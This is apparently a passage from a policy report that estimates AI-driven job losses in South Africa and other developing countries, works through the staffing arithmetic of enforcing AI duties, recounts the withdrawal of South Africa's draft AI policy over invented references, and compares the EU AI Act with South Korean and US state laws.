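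The labour force is about 25.4 million, so every 254,000 jobs lost add one percentage point to the strict rate if everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work. If half of the 504,000 people who lose their jobs in the high case gave up searching, the strict rate would rise only to about 35%. The wider rate, which would still include them, would rise from 44.0% to 45.7%.

Adoption accounts for most of the difference between the two columns. The World Bank reaches a similar conclusion about the next decade, when rapid technical progress might quadruple exposure in developing countries, while rapid adoption could multiply use by nearly 20. Exposure matters more if AI learns to do manual work. In the Bank's scenario for such a breakthrough, more than half of jobs in developing countries are exposed by 2035. With 50% exposure and nothing else changed, South Africa's high estimate doubles to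 about a million jobs, and the strict unemployment rate reaches 37.7%.

The high estimate could also be far too pessimistic. The developing-country firms in the Bank's surveys expected AI to increase their staff by 6% or 7% on average over three years. Growth of 6% in South Africa's formal sector, which employs 12.3 million people, would add about 740,000 jobs, more than AI displaces in the high case. However, managers tend to be optimistic about their own companies, and when a firm grows by taking a competitor's customers, the country gains fewer jobs than the firm does.

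Multiplying averages can understate job losses, because adoption is highest in information technology and professional services, where exposed jobs are also concentrated. A country in which 10% of all firms automate with AI may therefore lose more jobs than the low column shows. An official who has figures for each industry should estimate losses separately for banking, retail and government and add them up.

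A fuller model would also include displaced workers' moves into other jobs. The World Bank built one for Poland and found that AI could raise output but shift many people between occupations, and that the outcome depends on how easily they can move. A clerk who loses her job in Warsaw is far more likely to find another than one in Gqeberha, where many people are already out of work.

### Hiring of young workers

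An employer can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners. The clearest evidence comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025, cited by Gmyrek and colleagues) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The comparison allowed for conditions at each firm, so a bad year at one company does not explain the fall.

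Similar signs have appeared in Asia. The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced job advertisements in China, especially for entry-level, well-paid and highly educated workers in big cities. In India, advertisements for white-collar jobs exposed to AI also fell more steeply for beginners. Across South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to AI and where it can readily replace people.

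AI has had little effect on most other workers so far. A comparison of 84 economies between 2021 and 2025 found that advertisements for replaceable jobs fell sharply in high-income countries. The fall in low- and middle-income countries was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Advertisements are an imperfect guide, since many employers in poorer countries recruit through relatives or a notice on the gate, and a company may post fewer vacancies simply because fewer staff are leaving.

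South Africa has much to lose if entry-level jobs disappear. In upper-middle-income countries, about 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 are in jobs at risk of automation, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65. If South Africa matched the average for young workers, some 570,000 of its 5.5 million young workers would be in such jobs. Another 5 million young people are unemployed, and a fall in hiring would hurt them first, even if every young worker kept their job.

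### Call centres and outsourcing

Call centres, customer support and back-office work have given India and the Philippines many jobs that pay better than local alternatives. Kenya wants a larger share of this trade. South Africa subsidises call centres that serve foreign clients, partly because they hire young people with little experience. AI can now do much of this work in the client's own country.

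The most alarming figures come from research on one large online marketplace. Betai and Chen (2025), cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, found that after ChatGPT's launch the number of service positions outsourced to developing countries fell by an average of 39%, and the value of the contracts by 48%. The falls were largest for work requiring skills that AI could automate. A small group of workers moved to more complex and valuable tasks. The World Bank also reports a 39% fall on a major freelance platform but dates it to 2025.

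Freelance marketplaces adjust much faster than call centres. A client who needs a translation can switch to AI the same afternoon, whereas a British insurer may have a multi-year contract with a centre in Durban and must have a person available for complicated claims. The figures are therefore more useful as an early warning than as a measure of what has happened to agents in Durban or Manila.

Evidence from companies shows a smaller effect. Using data on about 196,000 firms, the World Bank estimates that job postings in South Asia fell by 1.6% after ChatGPT's release. The fall was larger at the local branches of multinationals, which can move work across borders more easily, and smaller at firms without foreign customers. The end of the pandemic technology boom could also have affected globally connected firms most, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

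Other studies that the Bank reviewed found no measurable effect on outsourcing, or an increase because AI made foreign workers more productive. Better translation could help or hurt South Africa's call centres. Agents in Cape Town could serve customers in Germany, but agents in other countries who speak little English could also compete for Cape Town's British clients.

Even a small export industry can matter a lot. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services accounted for only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Jordan has also built up service exports, in a region where youth unemployment exceeds 25–30% in some countries.

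### Data labelling

AI also creates work in some of these countries. Data labellers tag images, rate a model's answers and mark harmful text so that developers can train and test their systems. Much of this work goes to contractors and online pieceworkers in places such as Kenya, India and the Philippines.

The World Bank's analysis of vacancies gives a rough idea of where such jobs are. Middle-skill work such as data entry and analysis makes up a larger share of AI-related advertisements in developing countries outside China than in rich countries, where more of the advertisements are for jobs in cloud computing and AI development. But advertisements miss most piecework, and labour force surveys rarely count labellers as a separate occupation, so nobody can say with confidence whether the number of labelling jobs is growing.

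A government shouldn't count on data-labelling jobs to replace lost office jobs. According to UN News, AI can already do data entry efficiently, and simple labelling is similar work. Developers will still need people to judge difficult answers, but they may want doctors or lawyers instead of the school-leavers they once hired.

### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Most workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries would encounter AI outside an office. Nearly 90% of them work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and over half work for themselves. Otis and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Kenya to test whether AI could help such people earn more. They gave some small-business owners an AI assistant on WhatsApp for advice on matters such as stock, customers and marketing.

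The assistant's advice helped owners whose businesses were already doing well and hurt those whose businesses were struggling. The World Bank attributes this difference mainly to how owners used the assistant. Struggling owners tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit their business. For example, a shop with few customers might cut its prices on the assistant's recommendation and then sell the same amount for less money. More successful owners asked further questions, got more specific suggestions and carried them out more successfully.

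The trial used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and it is unclear whether better models have narrowed the gap. A current model might ask about the shop's costs before recommending a discount, which would protect weaker owners from some bad advice. But the owner would still have to describe the business accurately and recognise a suggestion that didn't fit.

Later evidence gives some reason to expect that it will persist. In the World Bank's 2026 surveys, firms with better management, higher productivity and a record of new products were more likely to use AI. In China, larger and more productive firms gained more from AI. These comparisons between firms fit the Kenyan result, but they don't prove that good management causes the gains.

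Tools built for a narrow purpose have a better record with people who start with little knowledge. In Ghana, two half-hour sessions a week with the AI tutor Rori produced nearly a year's worth of mathematics learning in eight months, at about $5 per pupil. Rori sets the exercises, so pupils don't have to decide which problem to ask about. A programme for struggling shopkeepers might likewise work better if it taught one skill, such as keeping accounts, instead of offering advice on everything.

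### Lost office jobs or more productive workers

Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does clerical tasks before a poorer country has created clerical jobs, so those jobs may never exist there. In today's rich countries, such jobs brought many women into paid work and gave young people a first step towards better positions. The loss would be hard to see because it would involve no layoffs.

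The World Bank is more hopeful. Developing countries are short of doctors, teachers and managers, and AI could let less experienced people do some of their work. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of medical images allowed clinics to screen 40% more patients a day for eye disease caused by diabetes. This expands a service people had gone without, so it needn't put anyone out of work. The Bank also thinks countries with many farmers and tiny businesses have fewer jobs to lose to AI.

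The disagreement is partly about what prevents employers from hiring. If a clinic has patients waiting but nobody able to read their medical images, AI can read them, and the clinic may then need more nurses. If a furniture shop has too few customers, making its bookkeeper faster will not lead it to hire a second one. South Africa has both problems, with shortages of skilled staff and millions of people who can't find work.

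The hopeful case also fits South Africa less well than it fits Kenya. About 73% of South Africa's workers are in the formal sector, where employers can automate clerical tasks, and relatively few people run the tiny businesses that AI advice might improve. The World Bank's average for developing countries may therefore understate South Africa's risk. But South Africa's banks, hospitals and larger firms are better equipped than most in Africa to use AI productively. We can't tell from the mix of jobs alone which effect will be larger.

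### What employment figures can detect

South Africa's labour force survey couldn't detect a loss as small as the low estimate, which is 38,000 jobs in total. Employment rose by 101,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as SAnews reported, which is more than twice that number. Finance, one of the most exposed industries, added 111,000 jobs in the same quarter. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in office work, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline in clerical jobs within a growing industry.

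A loss of 504,000 jobs over nine years would average only 56,000 a year, whereas the labour force grew by 198,000 in a single quarter. The economy had shrunk by 0.2% in the quarter before that. Economists looking only at the national unemployment rate couldn't separate the effect of AI from that of weak growth, a drought or a change in electricity prices.

Comparing similar groups over time would give a better answer. Stats SA could track how many people under 25 start work as clerks or call-centre agents, and compare them with beginners in less exposed jobs such as plumbing. It could also ask in its surveys whether employers use AI to assist staff or to do whole tasks. The government could ask the call-centre companies it subsidises to report their numbers of staff, new hires and calls handled. If calls rose while new hires fell for several quarters, officials would have a warning well before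 the national unemployment rate changed.

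## Measuring what the state can enforce before writing duties

Once a government has chosen the harms it wants to reduce and estimated the effect on jobs, it can start drafting duties for companies and public bodies. Every duty takes up the regulator's time. If a law contains more duties than the staff can check, careless firms will soon notice that nobody is checking, even as careful firms pay to comply. Officials can estimate the workload before the law passes by listing the proposed duties and doing simple arithmetic.

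### Five questions for each duty

A bill might require banks to test their credit-scoring software for unfair rejections. Before adding that duty, the drafters should be able to answer five questions about it in writing.

- **Who checks it?** The answer should be an office that already exists, or one with money set aside to create it. "The relevant authority" is not enough.
- **What skills does the check need?** A clerk can confirm that the bank has sent in a test report. Finding out whether the software disadvantages women takes a statistician with access to the bank's data.
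- **How often?** A single check before launch soon goes out of date, because the bank may retrain its software or switch to a new model.
- **What does it cost?** The estimate should include the regulator's hours and the bank's own expense, which the bank may pass on to borrowers.
- **What follows a breach?** Somebody needs the power to order a correction or impose a penalty, and ignoring the duty should cost the bank more than complying with it.

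If it is unclear how the state would enforce a duty, the duty may still be worth having in another form. For example, if the regulator has no statisticians, the law could require banks to pay for outside audits and let the regulator re-examine a few of them each year.

### An illustrative workload

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law classes 2,000 AI systems as high-risk and requires the regulator to assess each of them every year. If one assessment takes 80 hours, an assessor who works 1,600 hours a year can complete 20, so the regulator needs 100 assessors. A team of 12 would need more than eight years to assess every system once. Even if each assessment took half as long, the regulator would need 50 assessors.

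If an assessor costs R1 million a year, including office and equipment, the full staff of 100 costs R100 million and each assessment costs R50,000.

Now suppose the law instead covers ten developers of frontier models, and the regulator spends 200 hours a year on each, reading safety reports and asking questions. That takes 2,000 hours, or little more than one full-time post. The work needs rarer skills, however, and the regulator may have no way to punish a developer abroad. It also wouldn't reveal that a bank in Durban is rejecting the wrong applicants. A government that cares about both problems has to divide the team's time, perhaps like this:

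| Task for a team of 12 | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Question ten developers, 200 hours each | 2,000 |
| Read a short declaration for each of 2,000 systems, 2 hours each | 4,000 |
| Handle complaints and incidents | 5,200 |
| Assess 100 systems in full, 80 hours each | 8,000 |
| Total | 19,200 |

If the team picks the 100 systems at random, each one has a 5% chance of a full assessment in any year. Suppose complying costs a firm R400,000 a year and an assessment uncovers a breach half the time. A firm that cares only about money will ignore the duty unless the fine is above R400,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5), which is R16 million. South Africa's data protection law caps administrative fines at R10 million.

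The team can improve these odds by using the declarations and complaints to identify the 200 riskiest systems. If it assesses 100 of those each year, each one's chance of being assessed rises to 50%, and a fine of just over R1.6 million is enough to deter violations. The owners of the other 1,800 systems would then face little risk of assessment, so the team should keep some random checks. An order to stop using a system is also a deterrent, because it may cost a bank far more than a fine.

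The number of high-risk systems will probably be the least certain figure in a real estimate. A government could start by requiring its own departments to list the systems they use.

### What the global indices measure

Governments have written many AI policies in the past few years, but far fewer have created bodies to oversee them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) scored 135 countries out of 100 on how well they protect people affected by AI. Researchers in each country answered up to 382 questions about laws, policies and government activity between November 2023 and September 2025. Policies and action on them make up 60% of the score, civil society work makes up 10%, and wider conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity make up the other 30%. A country loses points if credible evidence shows that its government uses AI for purposes such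 as mass surveillance or social scoring.

The average score was about 35, with developed countries averaging 55 and developing countries 27. The number of the index's policy areas that countries cover, such as children's rights or public procurement, has grown proportionally faster in developing countries. Their average rose 83%, from 2.5 in the first edition in 2024 to 4.7 now, while the average for developed countries rose from 8.2 to 11.1. But 78% of the coverage in developing countries is non-binding, compared with 42% in developed ones.

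Adams and colleagues also counted cases in which a country gained enforceable rules in a policy area. Developed countries made 67 of the 76 gains, or 88%, but 51 of these came from the EU's AI Act and related EU laws, which the researchers counted separately for each of 21 member states. Excluding those, developing countries made 9 of the remaining 25 gains, or 36%. Peru, for example, adopted a binding decree that bans manipulative uses of AI. The index's "developing" group follows a UN classification that includes rich states such as Singapore, so its averages don't describe middle-income countries exactly.

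A rule can be binding and still have no one to enforce it. The AI Act required all 27 EU members to name enforcement bodies by August 2025, but only eight had formally done so, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026). Some of the gains in the index may therefore reflect rules that had no one to enforce them when the researchers recorded them.

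In the index, Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments had acted on their policies in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in developing countries. Their test is generous, since a training course counts as action. Among the 104 countries with a policy in force, 70 had run courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring results. Only 18% of all the countries studied require the government to disclose the algorithms it uses, so many governments would struggle to count their own high-risk systems.

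Chowdhury and Das, former civil servants from Bangladesh, cite another measure, the AGILE Index 2025, which tracks 40 countries. They report that middle-income countries trail high-income ones by over 40 percentage points on the ability to put regulation into practice. Because the sample is so small, the size of the gap may depend on which middle-income countries are in it. A minister also can't work out from the gap how many inspectors to hire.

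The cause of the gap is disputed. Chowdhury and Das think it is structural. They say new regulators in Bangladesh start with officials on loan from other ministries, most of whom know nothing about machine learning. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, argues in a foreword to the global index that lawyers and officials in developing countries have the skill to write binding rules. He thinks these countries lack bargaining power, because they depend on foreign technology they can't yet replace.

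Both explanations are plausible, but they apply to different parts of a regulator's work. A regulator without statisticians won't find the fault in a local bank's software, however strong the country's negotiating position. Even a well-trained regulator may find a breach by a foreign developer and be unable to act on it. Training and salaries would help much more with the bank than with the developer.

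### What Nigerian lawyers think of their institutions

Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, asked Nigerian lawyers whether their institutions were ready to regulate AI. They invited a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had joined the bar between 2005 and 2007, and 27 responded through an online form. In December 2024 they also held a group discussion with seven lawyers from fields such as banking and insurance.

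The participants had little confidence in the institutions' capacity. They worried about privacy and the lack of enforceable rules, and they wanted Nigeria to adapt its own model instead of copying a foreign law. Some were hopeful about AI if it came with strong legal oversight.

These answers are useful because they come from people who advise companies on whether a rule matters. They can't show what Nigerian lawyers in general believe, because only about 7% of the group replied, and those who did may have had stronger opinions than the rest. Lawyers may also tend to see law as the solution. The form closed in June 2024, two months before Nigeria's data protection authority announced a large fine against a bank, so the answers don't reflect that case.

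### The record of data protection authorities

Data protection law is the closest precedent for a general AI law. It applies to almost every organisation, the evidence is often technical, and a new authority usually has to enforce it. South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have passed such laws, and the time they took to impose fines gives a rough idea of how long enforcing an AI law might take.

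| Country | Law passed | An early fine | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2013 | R5 million, Department of Justice, 2023 | 10 |
| Brazil | 2018 | R$14,400, a small telemarketing firm, 2023 | 5 |
| Kenya | 2019 | KSh5 million, the phone maker Oppo, 2022 | 3 |
| Nigeria | 2023 | ₦555.8 million, Fidelity Bank, 2024 | 1 |

South Africa took so long mainly because the government did not bring most of the law into force until July 2020 and then gave organisations another year to comply. Nigeria looks quick partly because its authority could build on data protection regulations from 2019.

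The size of the fines matters as much as the delay. Brazil's fine was worth about $3,000. Kenya's law caps a fine at KSh5 million, about $40,000, or 1% of the firm's turnover, whichever is lower. That might hurt a small lender, but a frontier developer would hardly notice it. South Africa's fine was weak for a different reason. The regulator imposed it on a government department, so taxpayers bore the cost.

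A court order can sometimes achieve more than a fine. Kenya began rolling out Huduma Namba, a biometric identity system, before it had a strong data protection law. Okoro and colleagues recount that the High Court suspended the project because it violated privacy rights and risked discrimination against some ethnic groups. Courts can do this only when someone has the money and evidence to sue, so a regulator with few staff should be able to refer its findings to people who can.

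AI regulators in rich countries are much larger than the 12-person team in the example. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, has about 140 staff, according to Chowdhury and Das. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and about £66 million a year, but it had no legal power to make a developer cooperate or to stop a release.

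Neither body's headcount is a sensible target for a middle-income country. The EU office serves 27 countries, and much of the British institute's work is research that others can use. Using that research can save a small regulator many hours, but someone still has to inspect local banks and ministries.

Governments often plan new bodies without the money to run them. Rwanda's AI policy would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years, but by 2023 the country had raised $1.2 million, less than 2% of that. Ghana promised a Responsible AI Office in 2023, but Chowdhury and Das reported in April 2026 that it did not exist. Bangladesh's policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, and one of them, the data governance authority, will probably start with about a dozen officials. Kenya's proposed AI commissioner would also need staff and money.

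Chowdhury and Das recommend one well-funded regulator and a focus on two or three sectors. They also want governments to make their databases work together and train civil servants before they deploy AI. This is sensible advice for a country starting from very little, but South Africa already has experienced regulators for banking, competition and data protection.

### South Africa's draft policy

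South Africa's cabinet approved a draft AI policy on March 25, 2026, and the government published it on April 10 for 60 days of public comment. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is 86 pages long and covers topics from school lessons to supercomputers. It was meant to guide later rules for each sector, but would not have been a law itself.

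The draft proposed seven new bodies, which TechCentral listed under the headline "South Africa's draft AI policy is a bureaucrat's dream":

- a National AI Commission or Office to coordinate the policy
- an AI Ethics Board to oversee fairness and privacy
- an AI Regulatory Authority to audit and certify systems
- an AI Ombudsperson to hear people's challenges to automated decisions
- a National AI Safety Institute
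- an Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre
- an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people harmed by AI when it is hard to say who is liable

A forum would also have coordinated existing regulators, including the data protection authority and the central bank. The draft included no budget for any of the seven bodies.

The insurance fund attracted particular attention because the government modelled it on the Road Accident Fund, a state insurer for victims of road accidents. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* called the Road Accident Fund "embattled". An AI fund would spare a person wrongly refused a loan from having to prove whether the bank, the software firm or the model's developer was at fault. But its staff would still have to decide whether AI caused the loss, which is usually harder than establishing that a car hit someone. The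 Road Accident Fund also has a steady income from a fuel levy, which has no obvious equivalent for AI.

The timetable was unrealistic from the start. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies scheduled the final policy and the first draft rules for the financial year 2025/26, which had ended ten days before the draft policy appeared. Rules for high-risk uses were to take effect in 2026/27, the same year the government was to begin designing the institutions and looking for money to pay for them. Companies might therefore have had to follow rules before a regulator existed to explain or enforce them.

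### The invented references and the withdrawal

The policy lasted 16 days. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on April 24 about problems in the draft. The news site News24 then reported that at least six of the 67 sources in the reference list did not exist. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote that 10% or more of the academic references did not exist.

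Malatsi withdrew the draft on April 26. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had properly checked them. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control. The cabinet approved the withdrawal on June 5, and a notice in the Government Gazette made it official a week later.

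The department suspended two officials while it investigated. At a parliamentary hearing on May 26, its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. She traced the false references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. When the committee's chair asked whether the false references had come from that document, she did not confirm it, because the investigation was still under way.

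ITWeb reported that members of Parliament complained that the presentation focused on repairs and included too little about what had gone wrong. Some members feared that the two officials would become scapegoats for the department's lack of oversight. Malatsi accepted part of this criticism, acknowledging that the department had no system for catching undisclosed AI use and that he had not checked each reference himself.

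Malatsi appointed an unpaid panel of seven experts, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman, to help with the redraft. The panel reviews the evidence and advises, but the department still writes the policy.

The timetable has since slipped. In June the department planned to send a new draft to the cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027 (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). By September Malatsi was promising only that the draft would reach the cabinet by the end of March 2027 (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026). The public will be able to comment only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026), so the second consultation will open about a year after the first.

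In November the officials redrafting the policy told the same parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. An Act could give a regulator legal powers, which a policy alone cannot do. But the regulator would also need staff and a budget, and the state has not decided where either will come from.

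### Lack of capacity or carelessness

The false references are weak evidence that South Africa can't regulate AI. Looking up references requires no knowledge of AI, and one person spending ten minutes on each could have checked all 67 in about 11 hours. Institutions with far more money make the same mistake. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained invented references.

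A second South African case also points to carelessness. Shortly before the communications department suspended its officials, the home affairs department suspended two of its own over false AI-generated references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration (TechCentral, 2026). Home affairs has run immigration policy for decades, so a lack of expertise in the subject can't explain its error. Both departments needed a rule requiring someone to open every source before publication, which would cost very little.

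The rest of the draft is better evidence of limited capacity than its fake references. The department planned seven bodies without estimating their cost and scheduled the rules to come before the regulators. It listed several approaches to regulation, such as broad principles or laws for particular sectors, without choosing among them. This is partly defensible, because the department had called the draft a work in progress and deliberately left some of the wording open. But consultation can't show whether the country can afford an AI Regulatory Authority if nobody has estimated its cost.

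The most direct evidence comes from Malatsi himself, who conceded in May that the government lacked the skills to lead on AI policy, according to Moonstone. The panel shows that South Africa has people with those skills, but they work outside government. Unpaid experts can improve a document over a few months, but they cannot replace permanent staff who inspect companies every year. A regulator that depended on volunteers might find that the best ones also advise the firms it oversees.

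The officials' silence in November is harder to classify. Officials without permission to speak may understand the subject well, so the problem could lie with their superiors. Their silence still made it harder for Parliament to find out whether the new draft would be more realistic than the old one.

In the same affair, an outside organisation and a newsroom found within about two weeks what the department's own reviews had missed. They could do so because the government had published the full reference list. Requiring ministries to publish their tests of the software that decides benefit claims could likewise save a regulator work, because universities, journalists and advice centres could look for errors too. The regulator would still have to act on what they found.

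### Applying the test to the draft's proposals

Several proposals in the South African draft could be kept in a narrower form. The table applies the five questions to some of them, assuming the same 12-person team.

| Proposal in the draft | Main obstacle | A version the team could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and human rights impact assessments for all AI systems | Thousands of documents to read | Require them only where AI affects benefits, credit, hiring or policing, and publish those from public bodies |
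| Independent certification of high-risk systems | Each needs expert testing, again after major changes | Firms pay approved auditors, and the team repeats a sample of the tests |
| Plain-language notice when AI affects someone | Few, since customers can see whether they received one | Keep it, and give people a way to complain |
| Local accountability standards for foreign providers | Staff, evidence and property are abroad | Start with duties on the local bank or ministry that buys the system |
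| Insurance fund | No costed income, and causes are hard to prove | Record claims and losses for several years before deciding |

Outside auditors would reduce the team's work, but a firm can choose an auditor who is unlikely to find anything. The regulator could assign auditors itself, or remove an auditor from the approved list if repeated tests give very different results. Audit fees would also be harder for a start-up with five employees to pay than for a bank. A simpler test for small firms with less risky systems would limit the damage to hiring.

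Parliament could pass some duties now and bring them into force once the regulator has the staff to check them. Leaving the start date open risks a long delay, as it did with South Africa's data protection law, where almost seven years passed before most of it took effect. An AI law could instead set a deadline for each duty to take effect and require the minister to report every six months on how many assessors the regulator has hired.

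## Comparing the EU AI Act with other national rules

Governments writing their first AI law usually start from the EU's AI Act, but South Korea, California, Japan and China have taken different approaches. One useful comparison is how much work each law creates for developers and for regulators. When a law requires developers to publish safety plans, a developer may spend months writing one, while an official can confirm in minutes that it is online. Requiring officials to approve every recruitment tool puts much more of the work on the state.

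### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by their use and, separately, general-purpose models by their capabilities. As Euronews (2025) explained, high-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. The list also covers some policing uses, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The company that builds a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee it. Before selling the system, the company must complete a conformity assessment, which is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone uses the company can do the assessment itself, but some biometric systems and regulated products need an approved outside assessor.

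The employer or bank that uses the system has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge and tell the people affected. Public bodies and lenders must also assess how the system could affect fundamental rights.

Each EU country needs one authority to approve outside assessors and another to inspect systems on the market and deal with breaches. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

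### Powerful models under the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties for developers apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations can still argue, under Article 52, that the model is an exception. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class.

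Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not require an outside tester, so the developer can do all of this itself.

The Commission's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Its safety chapter covers risks such as major accidents, loss of control and help with biological or chemical weapons. For weapons, the Code includes tests of human uplift, which measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Developers that sign the Code agree not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable.

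Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it binds only those that sign it. Following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only an official European technical standard could do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. A country that copied Article 55 alone would therefore get a short list of broad duties and have to write the details itself.

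The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's duties on model developers. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $300 million.

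Even the AI Office buys outside technical help on systemic risk. It has divided this work into five contracts, and the evaluation group METR holds the one on loss of control.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and changed

The EU amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring software, were due to apply from August 2026. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new date as December 2, 2027. Rules for systems built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

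The Omnibus also tightened some rules. It bans explicit deepfakes (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026) and gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Office now supervises many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and those developers report serious incidents to it instead of to a national authority. Companies, however, have more freedom to process sensitive personal data when they check a system for bias.

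Developers of powerful AI models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The AI Office took on its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026, a date the Omnibus left unchanged, according to ComplexDiscovery. The EU can therefore already fine the developer of a frontier model for skipping safety tests, while an employer in Paris has another year before the high-risk rules apply to its recruitment software.

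### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on January 22, 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as a less stringent version of the EU's law. The act applies to "high-impact" AI, generative AI and very powerful systems. According to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), high-impact uses include hiring, lending, health care, school assessment and decisions by public bodies. Companies must have plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, and must tell users when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI. Unlike the EU's law, the act does not ban any AI practices.

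The science ministry then narrowed the law through its decree and guidelines. Hiring software, for example, counts as high-impact only if it is fully automated, so a company can avoid the duties by having a person make the final decision. The ministry acknowledged that few systems other than highly automated cars currently qualify.

The guidelines also changed who gets protection. If a start-up in Seoul sold recruitment software to a retailer, both companies would have duties to protect the job applicant under rules like the EU's. In South Korea the retailer counts as a "user", so the start-up has to protect the retailer. The guidelines recommend considering the applicant as well, but the law protects applicants only through an impact assessment that companies must "endeavor" to carry out. Copying this approach in a country with as many job-seekers as South Africa would leave out the people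 who most need protection.

For the most powerful systems, Article 32 requires the company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and to send the results to the ministry. These duties apply only if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly affect people's lives, safety or rights. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but have no duties under Article 32. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the threshold, and only a few American ones were thought to have passed it.

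The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and a company that breaks Article 32 is fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which could cost a large developer far more than the fine.

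Even this lighter law took officials a lot of work. The ministry gathered about 80 experts and had several public institutes write the guidelines. It also runs a help desk for companies. Park thinks hasty drafting of the law made this work harder. Before the law passed, the chairman of a parliamentary committee argued for approving it first and fixing any gaps later. A presidential council has since called for amendments. Park led the drafting of an earlier proposal that the council's plan drew on, so he is not a neutral observer, but the text of the law supports his criticism about job applicants.

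*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, opposes the law's computing threshold and argues that paperwork may not make products safer. It recommends that South Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems after companies deploy them. Such tests would reveal more than reports do, but they need people who can design and run them.

### California, New York and Washington

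California's SB 53 regulates frontier developers mainly by requiring disclosure. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

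California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state can enforce these duties without a laboratory, but it cannot easily tell whether a well-written safety plan is any good. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that the law has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

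New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

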